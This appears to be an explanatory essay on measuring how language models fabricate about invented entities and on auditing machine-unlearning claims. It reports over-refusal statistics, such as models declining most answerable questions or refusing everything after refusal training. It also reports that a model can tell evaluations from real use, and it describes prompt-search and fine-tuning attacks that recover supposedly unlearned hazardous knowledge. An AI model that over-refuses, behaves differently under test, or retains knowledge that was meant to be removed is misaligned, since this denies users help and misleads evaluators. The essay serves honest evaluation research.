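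Larger models were not consistently better. In Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, the rate of making up locations for invented events and other entities fell from 33% in the smallest model to 16% in the 14-billion-parameter model, then rose to 43% in the 32-billion one. Llama's 70-billion-parameter model also did worse than the 8-billion one on most questions, but Jung and Gonen compared version 3.3 of the larger model with version 3.1 of the smaller. The version seems to matter a great deal, since in HalluLens the 70-billion model accepted 24% of invented names in version 3.1 and 41% in version 3.3. The rate probably rose because Meta changed how it trained the model to respond to users.

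The reasoning models fabricated more than most other models. GPT-OSS-20B did better at its medium reasoning setting than at low, but the comparison covers only the replies it finished. On questions about where a term came from, it ran out of space before reaching an answer about three quarters of the time.

For HalluLens, Bang and colleagues mixed parts of real names to make new animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, and had language models invent businesses, events and products. The 13 models they tested, all from 2024, accepted between 7% and 86% of the names as real. Four of these models also answered the questions about all 62,411 PhantomBench names, and they fabricated much less often on that test. Qwen 2.5 7B accepted 49% of the HalluLens names but fabricated in only 9% of its PhantomBench replies, while Mistral 7B accepted 86% and fabricated in 34%. Llama 3.1 8B did best of the four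 and Mistral 7B worst on both tests, but the other two swapped ranks. A fabrication rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

Web search changes what such a test measures. Jung and Gonen noticed that the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often search before answering, and that this helps them abstain, probably because the search finds nothing. They give no figures for this. A model that abstains for this reason is relying on the lack of search results rather than recognizing that it lacks the knowledge itself. It may still fabricate in a hospital or government office that forbids searches, or when a search for a real but obscure term returns a few unhelpful pages.

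### Models that decline too much

A model could get a perfect score on invented names by declining every question, so a test also needs questions with answers. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) measures the abstention rate, $A$, on questions the model should decline and the over-abstention rate, $O$, on questions it should answer. The difference $A - O$ is 1 for an ideal model and 0 for a model that declines every question or none.

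HalluLens lets us compare the two rates because Bang and colleagues also asked the models 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia. The last three columns below divide the replies to those questions, so they add up to 100% apart from rounding.

| Model | Declined, invented names | Declined, real questions | Right, real questions | Wrong, real questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 83% | 9% | 8% |
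| Llama 3.1 405B | 93% | 57% | 32% | 12% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60% | 64% | 18% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70% | 16% | 18% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 4% | 53% | 43% |

Llama 3.1 8B declined nearly as many real questions as invented ones, so its $A - O$ is only about 4 percentage points, compared with 54 for GPT-4o, even though Llama looks much more trustworthy on invented names alone. Claude 3 Haiku declined real questions slightly more often than invented ones. Jung and Gonen found the same tendency in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, which abstained most on invented names and also relatively often on well-documented concepts.

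A model can train on a page without storing a particular detail from it, and it should then decline a question about that detail. Bang and colleagues nevertheless call every refusal of a real question a false refusal, because the developers almost certainly trained the models on Wikipedia. Haiku may have been right to decline many of the questions it did.

A reply that abstains can also contain fabrications. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found that 23 made specific claims about related things. Of those 23, 11 included some false information, which is 17.2% of all 64. With so few replies, the true share could be from about 10% to 28%. When asked about the invented "Delta Air train crash", for example, Mistral 7B replied that it wasn't a widely known incident, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport in November 2017. The fabrication rates exclude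 these errors because the judge had counted the replies as abstentions. The false claims are about real airports and airlines, so someone has to check each one, which invented names were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Whether invented names stand for real unknowns

Few people will ever ask about an invented event like the Delta Air train crash, so the results matter mainly if models treat real things they know nothing about in the same way. This is the third premise of the argument from withholding. Jung and Gonen tested it with rare concepts, which appear at most 15 times in the Dolma corpus, and common ones, which appear at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of eight models, four questions, and either terms or names, abstention on invented concepts correlated at 0.777 with abstention on rare ones, but at only 0.306 with abstention on common ones.

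They also sorted the abstentions into five types, such as admitting uncertainty, suggesting a similar real term, or asking for more context. They measured the distance between two groups of concepts as half the sum of the absolute differences in each type's share, so 0 means identical patterns and 1 means no overlap. The median distance was 0.09 between invented and rare concepts and 0.43 between invented and common ones. When models abstained on common concepts, their answers often treated the thing as real but gave no date or place for it. These results are fairly good evidence that a typical model responds to an obscure term much as it does to an invented one.

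The correlations are less convincing than they look. If every model abstained exactly half as often on rare concepts as on invented ones, the correlation would still be 1, because correlation doesn't measure whether the two rates are equal. Some models also abstain more than others on nearly everything, which would raise the correlation even if they couldn't distinguish rare concepts from any others. The correlation for common concepts may be low partly because most models seldom abstain on them, which leaves little variation.

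A correlation across settings also doesn't show that a model is ignorant of any particular rare fact. A term with 15 matches in Dolma may have hundreds in a larger corpus, and one model may have learned it while another has not. PhantomBench can help predict how often a model will fabricate about obscure diseases in general, but it can't show whether the model knows a particular one.

Invented statements may also be less familiar to a model than most real things it does not know. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, compared made-up statements (for example, that the city of Norminsk is in Jamoates) with statements from well-known fiction. The made-up ones were less predictable to the 21 models tested. When 100 made-up statements about cities preceded a true one in the prompt, the typical model stopped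 accepting about half of the true statements it had accepted before. With statements from well-known fiction, it stopped accepting about a quarter. When testing honesty with invented names, it is therefore safer to ask each question in a new conversation, because a long run of such names could affect later answers.

### Names that sound invented

A model may decline a question because the name sounds made up, without assessing its own knowledge. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on questions about invented entities. It declined 12 of 30 questions about places with obviously invented names, such as what the capital of Karvistan is, but only 4 of 30 questions that sounded more plausible, such as who signed the Treaty of Valmora.

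The test also included questions about real things. The model correctly answered all 20 questions about obscure facts, such as the capital of Nauru, but only 6 of 10 about real things with invented-sounding names, such as Vanuatu. It declined none of these questions, so odd names did not lead it to deny that real places exist.

The study suggests that names matter, but the samples are very small, and the obvious and subtle inventions differ in more than their names, since one group includes capitals and the other treaties. Because the model knew the obscure facts, the study can't show whether it treats inventions like real things it doesn't know.

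The results from PhantomBench also support this. Models fabricated more often about an invented name when it looked more natural to a language model, and when it was closer to the real name it came from. The correlations are only about 0.2, but they have the same sign in all seven models tested. Human raters found the invented names of events and other entities somewhat less plausible than real rare ones (3.71 versus 4.29 on average, on a five-point scale), though this difference could be due to chance. They also found the invented names less specific. If real obscure names do look more natural than invented ones, tests that use invented names will make models seem more cautious than they are.

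How the names are made can matter even more. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the names that Bang and colleagues made by mixing those of real species and medicines, but only 19% of those generated by language models. The researchers had already found that models often identify names they had generated as fake, so they used two models to propose names and a third to combine them. But the two groups of names also cover different kinds of things. Few cafés are famous, so it is sensible to doubt an unfamiliar one, whereas "Penapis lusitanica" looks like something from a reference book.

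Some test designers deliberately choose names that look invented. *MemoReason* (2026) replaces real names in documents to test how models reason about what they read. Under its prompt, the new names must be plausible "while still looking clearly invented", and they cannot be ordinary first names, surnames or city names. This suits a reading test, which aims to stop models from relying on memory, but in an honesty test the same names would show a model which questions to decline.

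A developer could train a model to reject invented names. None of these studies shows that a developer has done so, but models can recognize some tests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activations appear largely to distinguish evaluations from real use, though this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

Itai and colleagues' question pairs are a good starting point for testing whether a model is relying on the name. They took real questions that people had typed into Google and had a model replace the real entity with a fictional one of the same type. "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" becomes "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" Only the name changes, so no other wording can explain a difference in the replies. But *Pride and Prejudice* is famous as well as real, so it would help to add an obscure real novel with a similar title,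 along with odd-sounding real names and ordinary-sounding invented ones. The tester could also check whether a simple classifier can learn to tell the real names from the invented ones by spelling alone, since a language model could then do the same.

Planting allows a stricter test. An experimenter can generate pairs of names by the same random process, so that neither name sounds more invented, then plant a biography for one name in each pair and withhold the other. A model that judges by the name will decline to answer about both groups at the same rate, while one that can tell what it has learned will answer about the planted people and decline the withheld ones. The experimenter should first confirm that the model learned the planted biographies, and also test a copy of the model without them, because planting can make a model more willing to treat unfamiliar names as real.

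### A familiar person and an unknown detail

Invented entities do not cover what may be the hardest case, a question about an unknown detail of someone the model knows well. A model asked for the name of a famous footballer's first school can probably list the player's clubs, goals and transfers, but its training data may never have mentioned the school. Recognizing the person seems to make a model more likely to answer, since strengthening the "known" feature in *Do I Know This Entity?* led to more fabrication.

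The closest evidence comes from the Wikipedia questions in HalluLens, most of which ask about a detail of a real topic. GPT-4o declined 4% of them and got 43% wrong. It therefore declined about 9% of the questions it did not answer correctly, compared with 58% of those about invented names. Qwen 2.5 14B declined 20% and 70%, respectively. Ten of the 13 models declined more often on invented names than on questions about real topics that they failed to answer correctly, the exceptions being Llama 3.1 8B and the two Claude models.

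The comparison is rough because the real questions ask for a single fact and the invented ones mostly ask for a description. Some wrong answers may also be honest mistakes in recall. Even so, GPT-4o's gap is so large that its score on invented names would be a poor guide to how often it admits not knowing a detail.

Results for the newest models also come from real facts. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) covers fields such as law, health and business. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining doesn't lower it. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67. It got 79% right, so it must have got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 9% or so. Of the questions it didn't get right, it therefore gave a wrong answer to more than half. Gemini 4 Carbon did so for only 4%, the lowest rate of any model.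 LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate at 8%, so a low rate doesn't require much knowledge.

This doesn't show that Gemini 4 Carbon is more honest than Fable 5.2. If a model thinks an answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it changes the net score by

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

on average, so it pays to answer whenever $p$ is above one half. A model could follow this rule, report its confidence truthfully, and still be wrong on many questions. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on the public questions from the same benchmark, without web search. The model abstained less than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was about the same. Without the model's confidence in each answer, we can't tell how many of the extra wrong answers were reasonable guesses.

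An experimenter could invent 200 people, give each a biography with the same number of facts that can't be inferred from one another, and randomly leave one fact out of each biography. Planting many differently worded copies of each incomplete biography in the training data would make the people as familiar to the model as minor celebrities. This method would be better than asking for very recent details about famous people, which would also be absent from training, because the date in those questions would give the model a reason to decline. The experimenter would then ask for the missing facts, alongside the same kinds of facts about people whose biographies include them. If a biography leaves out where someone went to school, the model should be able to say who the person is and still admit that it doesn't know the school.

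## What planted entities show about unlearning claims

If someone asks a company to delete personal data that it has already used to train a language model, retraining the model without the data would solve the problem, but doing this for every request is far too expensive. Unlearning methods try to reach the same result by altering the trained model. Researchers often test these methods on invented people because they can then afford to retrain as well and compare the two models.

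### Why unlearning research turned to invented people

An unlearned model should match the retain model, which is trained the same way but without the forget set. Large language models usually have no retain model for comparison. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) points out that full retraining is generally infeasible at this scale and that outside auditors cannot get the training data.

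TOFU's invented authors remove both obstacles. They enter the model through fine-tuning, so an experimenter with two graphics cards can train a second model that never sees some of them. Nobody else had written about them when the dataset came out, so leaving out an author's 20 question-answer pairs removes all the training data about that author. For a real person, the developer would first have to find every document that mentions that person. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that this is a major challenge, and TOFU does not cover it.

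### How TOFU scores an unlearned model

Maini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5 on all 200 authors. Llama's replies then reproduced 98% of the wording of the correct answers, up from 36%, so it had learned them. The researchers trained the retain models the same way, but without the 2, 10 or 20 authors in the forget set. Then they applied four simple unlearning methods to the models trained on all 200. The first, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse to make the correct answers less probable. Two others do the same while trying to preserve what the model knows about the remaining authors. The fourth trains the model to answer questions about the forgotten authors with "I do not know the answer" or something similar.

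To compare an unlearned model with the retain model, they use a truth ratio. For a question $q$, let $\tilde a$ be a reworded version of the correct answer and $\hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_5$ five similar but wrong answers. The ratio is

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}},$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, so the exponents correct for length. The correct answer is reworded because the model may have memorized the original sentence.

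For example, the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction, and one of the wrong answers is romance. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives the correct answer a length-adjusted probability of 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.3 on average, so $R = 0.5$. The retain model, which was never trained on text about Montenegro, might give 0.4 to both, so $R = 1$. Unlearning should raise $R$ to about 1. If it raises $R$ to 3, it has gone too far, because a model without any information about Montenegro should not rate the correct answer as much less likely than the wrong ones.

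Forget quality compares the ratios for the whole forget set. If $F_u(r)$ and $F_r(r)$ are the shares of questions with a ratio of at most $r$ in the unlearned and retain models, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between them,

$$D = \max_r \left|F_u(r) - F_r(r)\right|,$$

and converts it into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. This p-value is the forget quality, and a value above 0.05 counts as a pass.

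The result depends heavily on the number of questions. Suppose 70% of the ratios are below 0.8 in the unlearned model and 45% in the retain model, and that this is the largest gap, so $D = 0.25$. With two forgotten authors (40 questions), the p-value is about 0.16 and the method passes. With 20 authors (400 questions), the same gap gives a p-value of about 3 in 100 billion and the method fails. A pass on the smallest forget set therefore shows only that any difference between the two models is too small to detect with 40 questions.

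Model utility measures how much the model still knows about the remaining authors, real authors and the world. It is the harmonic mean of nine scores, so one very low score pulls it down sharply. If eight scores are 0.8 and the ninth is 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.72, but the harmonic mean is 0.30.

None of the four methods passed on the two-author forget set, even after ten rounds of unlearning. Some passed on larger sets, but the resulting models were unusable. One model answered a question about an author's plans with "running running running". The damage was worst for subjects similar to the ones being unlearned. When Llama unlearned ten authors with one of the methods, its answers about the remaining invented authors got much worse, its answers about real authors less so, and its answers about world facts hardly at all.

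### Passing the questions without forgetting the person

Later methods scored better on TOFU, but a good score doesn't always mean the model has forgotten. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 72 unlearning papers from that year and found that 82% tested forgotten and retained material with separate sets of questions. To show how easily a method can exploit this, they wrote a filter that blocks any exchange containing a forgotten author's full name. It refused at least 99.7% of the questions about forgotten authors and none of the others, without any change to the model's weights. The one question it missed used only a surname.

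Thaker and colleagues also combined two TOFU questions in one prompt, one about the forgotten Nikolai Abilov and one about the retained Adwoa Ampomah. A retrained model answered only the Ampomah question correctly, as it should. The model trained to say "I do not know" refused to answer either question. A method that uses a classifier to recognize questions about forgotten material answered both correctly, which showed that the model still contained the information about Abilov.

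Automatic scores can also miss a fact that the model has reworded. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a popular unlearning method cut the probability of a sentence about the language in which the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes from 0.98 to 0.06. The model then replied "She mainly writes in English", which is the correct answer in fewer words. Li, Wang and colleagues explain that the probabilities of all possible replies add up to one, so lowering the probability of one reply raises that of others, which are often paraphrases. This is plausible, but "English" is also an easy guess. The retain model's reply to the same question would help to show whether the unlearned model remembered the answer.

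Refusals cause a different problem, which is clearest in *FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025). *FAME* uses 1,000 invented actors and directors, 200 in each of five languages, with 20 facts about each, including a home address and a phone number. Some of these people never appear in the fine-tuning data, so they are withheld twins. The table shows results for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The first three columns measure how closely its replies match the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the score of a membership test on the forgotten people.

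| Model | Retained people | Forgotten people | Withheld twins | Membership test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 80.5 | 79.5 | 29.0 | 0.935 |
| Retain model | 86.3 | 29.2 | 28.6 | 0.499 |
| Gradient ascent | 36.3 | 34.7 | 24.4 | 0.557 |
| Gradient ascent, limiting other changes | 75.2 | 38.1 | 28.5 | 0.844 |
| Trained to say "I do not know" | 92.3 | 0.1 | 19.7 | 0.911 |

A model that knows nothing about a person scores about 29, because even a wrong answer repeats the name and the form of the correct one. The last method scores 0.1. It would rank first if judged only by how rarely the model gives the right answer, but the membership test still detects that the model saw these people. Savelli and colleagues call the refusals "a telltale sign" of earlier exposure. If a chatbot refuses in this way only for people who have asked to be forgotten, anyone can find out who they are.

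When asked for the birth date of the invented Monica Hughes, the retain model gives a wrong date in 1984 rather than refusing. The method in the fourth row gives a date in January 1987. Hughes was born in March 1987, so only the year is correct. One correct year could be luck, but comparing the method's errors with the retain model's over many people would show whether the method had left part of the date in the model.

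### Other languages and related facts

Each person in FAME appears in only one language, so the set cannot show whether a model that has unlearned facts about someone in English can still produce them in French. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested this with a multilingual version of TOFU and found that conclusions about whether unlearning had worked could change with the language. The experiment covered only one unlearning method, but it supports the paper's recommendation that benchmarks report which ways of reaching a fact they have tested.

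A model may also work out a forgotten fact from others it has kept. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give the example of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still knows that it has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. For each fact a model was supposed to have forgotten, they used a database of real-world facts to find related statements and asked the model whether each was true. They then gave the statements it accepted with enough confidence to a stronger model, which tried to infer the missing fact. They conclude that existing evaluations overestimate how well unlearning works, and that even related facts the model is unsure of can reveal the missing fact.

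A retain model, which is trained from scratch without the deleted data, might still be able to infer a deleted fact from the data that remains. If so, an unlearned model that makes the same inference matches the result of retraining but is not ignorant of the fact. These two standards agree for an invented person whose facts are independent of one another, but often not for a real person. For example, if a city's website still lists its former mayors, deleting a politician's biography will not stop a model from working out what the politician's job was. An unlearning claim should therefore specify which standard is meant.

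### Unlearning facts from pretraining

TOFU and FAME both add their facts by fine-tuning, whereas a model usually learns about a real private person during pretraining. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) list this mismatch as one of three main flaws in current tests for models that handle images as well as text, in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* A fact learned in fine-tuning may be easier to remove than one learned among trillions of other tokens. In theory, unlearning also gets harder when the model it is supposed to match depends more on the retained data (*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, 2026), which is another reason to expect difficulty with real facts.

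Hubble allows a more realistic test because its biographies and book passages were part of pretraining. Wei and colleagues used the model with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of training text, and took the items that appeared 256 times in that text. They tried to make the model forget half of these items and keep the other half, with withheld items as a third group. Ideally, the model would then do no better on the first half than the standard model, which was trained without the insertions, and would perform as before on everything else.

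None of the three methods Wei and colleagues tried achieved this, even after a search for the best settings. All three made the model worse on the items it was supposed to forget, the items it was supposed to keep, and the withheld items. The methods seem to have removed knowledge of biographies or old books in general, as well as of particular ones. Wei and colleagues had used ordinary Wikipedia text as the example of what to preserve. Replacing it with the items they wanted to keep did not solve the problem, and two of the three methods did worse.

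The standard model is an imperfect target, because a true retain model would have trained on the kept items. The original model's score on the withheld biographies better estimates what a retain model would score on the forgotten ones. This doesn't affect the finding that all three methods damaged the kept items.

The test also used only the highest dose. A private person might appear on only two or three pages. The model may have learned those facts so weakly that a gentler method could remove them, or it may never have learned them, in which case any method would seem to succeed.

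### Checking the experiment before the score

Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, check for that last problem before they interpret any result. For models that answer multiple-choice questions about images, they require the original model to score at least 15 percentage points higher than the retain model on the forget set. A benchmark of fictitious people failed this check with their training setup. The original model answered 18.9% of the questions correctly and the retain model 6.2%, which left little for an unlearning method to remove.

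Duplicates, scoring errors and faulty code can also undermine unlearning claims. One popular test has 4,377 entries but only 1,175 different questions, so a random split leaves copies of about half the forget set in the data the model is meant to keep. One lenient scoring rule gave a model 87% when its answers were compared with the correct letters and 84% when compared with wrong ones. Two common coding mistakes almost completely prevented the model from memorizing the forget set, yet training finished without an error message.

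With these problems fixed, Khan and colleagues produced 234 unlearned models. In the main experiments, the retain models answered 77% to 85% of the forget questions correctly, because they could work out many answers without having trained on them. An unlearned model that gets 30% right is therefore further from the retain models than one that gets 75%. Of the 170 unlearned models that still did well on retained questions, 132 had moved closer to the retain model's scores, but 159 had moved further from it in their internal activations. Part of that shift may reflect the size of the edit, since any change to the weights changes the activations.

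Khan and colleagues also reordered the options in forget questions that a model had got wrong. On one test, the unlearned models then answered 25% of these questions correctly in every new order, compared with 6% for the retain model. The researchers take this as a sign that the unlearning had only suppressed some knowledge.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. The retain model got only about 18 of the 100 questions wrong, so its 6% amounts to one question. Those 18 were the questions it couldn't work out, while the unlearned models failed on many easier ones. A fairer comparison would use only questions that the retain model gets wrong. Asking about facts that nobody can infer, such as an invented person's phone number, would avoid this problem.

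### Whether a recovery test finds facts or supplies them

More demanding tests try to recover the missing answers from an unlearned model by training it a little further, often on material outside the forget set, or by searching automatically for a prompt that brings them back. Critics of unlearning take recovered answers as proof that the methods only suppress knowledge. Feng and colleagues recount a result by Łucki and others on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Unlearning had cut a model's score from 64.4% to 29.9%, and further training on five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%.

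Feng and colleagues reply that such tests may put the information back themselves. Their main example is a prompt of 100 tokens, which a search had produced and which raised an unlearned model's score on about 1,300 four-option questions to nearly 55%. The model has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so the prompt can hold

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}.$$

Specifying the right option for 55% of the questions takes

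$$1{,}300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 = 1{,}430 \text{ bits}.$$

The prompt therefore has room for all the answers the model got right, though far less information would be enough. Guessing alone gets 25% right, and by a standard result in information theory, raising this to 55% takes as little as 0.29 bits per question, or about 380 bits in total.

But the calculation shows only that the answers would fit, not that they were there. The search used fewer than ten questions, whose answers carry at most 20 bits. It was also designed to keep the unlearned model's internal states close to those of the original, and more information could have entered that way. It is unclear whether enough entered to answer hundreds of other questions.

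To support their argument, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorized them, then searched for a prompt using that model and seven of the questions. When they gave the prompt to the original Llama, its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. So a prompt can raise a score even if no unlearning has taken place. This prompt may have contained answers or helped the model make better use of what it already knew.

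Question format also affects the score. With the search-generated prompt, the unlearned model scored 53.9% when it chose a letter but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer. Feng and colleagues conclude that the higher figure may overstate what the model knows. But skill at multiple choice can't by itself explain getting more than half the questions right. The information needed to do so came from the model, the prompt or the questions themselves, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

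The five-example result is harder to explain if the knowledge was gone, because five examples from the retain set contain very few of the missing answers, if any. Training on them could still teach a model something general about the test, just as training on some of TOFU's invented authors helped Phi-1.5 with questions about others. But a 32-point improvement, which nearly restored the original score, looks much more like the result of knowledge the model still had.

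### Withheld twins as a control

Experimenters can settle most of this dispute by using withheld twins. Suppose an experimenter invents 600 people, plants a random 300 in the training data, and later has the model unlearn them. The experimenter then applies the same recovery test to all 600. The model never saw the other 300, the withheld twins, so any answers the test gets about them must come from the test itself or from guessing. The twins' score can therefore be the baseline in the same correction for guessing as before.

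If a test recovers 60% of the answers about forgotten people and 45% of those about their fictional twins, the model still held about 27% of the facts. If both scores are 45%, the test has found no evidence that the model kept any of the facts, although someone without the twins might have reported that it kept nearly half.

The comparison is fair only if the test treats both groups alike. The tester must not train the model on any of the facts in question, so any examples the test needs should be about other people. Using the original model to search for a prompt is also a problem. That model was trained on facts about the planted people but not their twins, so the prompt could contain facts about the planted people only. To rule this out, the tester can give the same prompt to the retain model. If the retain model can also answer questions about the forgotten people, the answers came from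 the prompt.

The choice of facts can also limit how many of them a prompt could supply. If each of the 300 planted people has a random eight-digit number, the numbers contain nearly 8,000 bits in total. A 100-token prompt has room for only about 56 of them. If a test with such a prompt recovered 100 numbers, the model must still have held some of them. Further training can add much more information than a prompt can, so tests that use it need the twins.

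If the test recovers no more about the forgotten people than about their twins, it may be too weak. Measuring its sensitivity requires a model that is known to hold the facts but doesn't give them. One way to get such a model is to train a copy from before unlearning to refuse questions about the planted people. The experimenter should confirm that the copy still holds the facts, for instance by checking that it gives them again when the refusal training is undone, and then count how many the test recovers from the refusing copy. The test could include a probe like Dingeto's, which reads whether a model recognizes the right option and adds little information of its own.

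### What an unlearning certificate could state

With these controls, a developer or auditor could issue a certificate with a definite meaning. The table shows a possible certificate with made-up results.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | Invented private people, each with a random eight-digit number that the model could give before unlearning |
| Dose | 16 differently worded pages per person, spread over pretraining |
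| Tests | Direct and indirect questions in five languages, a prompt search and brief further training, each with a stated limit |
| Controls | 300 withheld twins, of whose numbers the tests recovered none |
| Sensitivity | The tests recovered 240 of 300 numbers from a copy trained to refuse, so at least about 76% |
| Result | The tests recovered none of 300 forgotten numbers, so at most about 1% |
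| Bound | The model still holds at most about 1.3% of such numbers |
| Side effects | Change in accuracy on 300 planted people whom the model was meant to keep |

The 1% limit comes from the rule of three. Dividing it by the 76% sensitivity gives the 1.3% bound, which holds with at least 90% confidence.

The bound assumes that the tests recover what unlearning leaves behind as easily as what the refusing copy hides. This may be wrong, since refusal training probably changes the model less. Trying several kinds of suppression and using the lowest sensitivity would make the certificate safer. A stronger test could still find knowledge that these tests missed, so the certificate should list the tests and the date. Maini and colleagues cite a proof by Thudi and others that in some cases nobody can audit unlearning, even with a complete record of training.

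The population is the hardest part to get right. The example covers only facts that the model could readily give before unlearning, not those it stored but could never retrieve. It provides little evidence about a footballer with thousands of pages, or about someone whose job and home town the model could infer from pages about their family. The developer also has a complete list of the pages that mention the planted people, but could overlook a page about a real person. The model may then still know its contents, even if the method removes everything on the list.

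A developer who knows which people are invented could also work harder to remove them than to remove real people. The auditor should therefore choose the invented people, keep the list secret, and submit deletion requests for them through the same channel that real people use. The audit would then test the developer's search for the relevant pages as well as its unlearning method.

A developer can avoid much of this testing by planning for deletion before training. Qiu and colleagues describe methods that divide the training data into parts and save copies of the model trained on only some of them. To remove a person's data, the developer goes back to a copy that wasn't trained on it and retrains from there. This guarantees that the data did not influence the new model, provided the developer found all of it. These methods can't help with a model already trained in the usual way.
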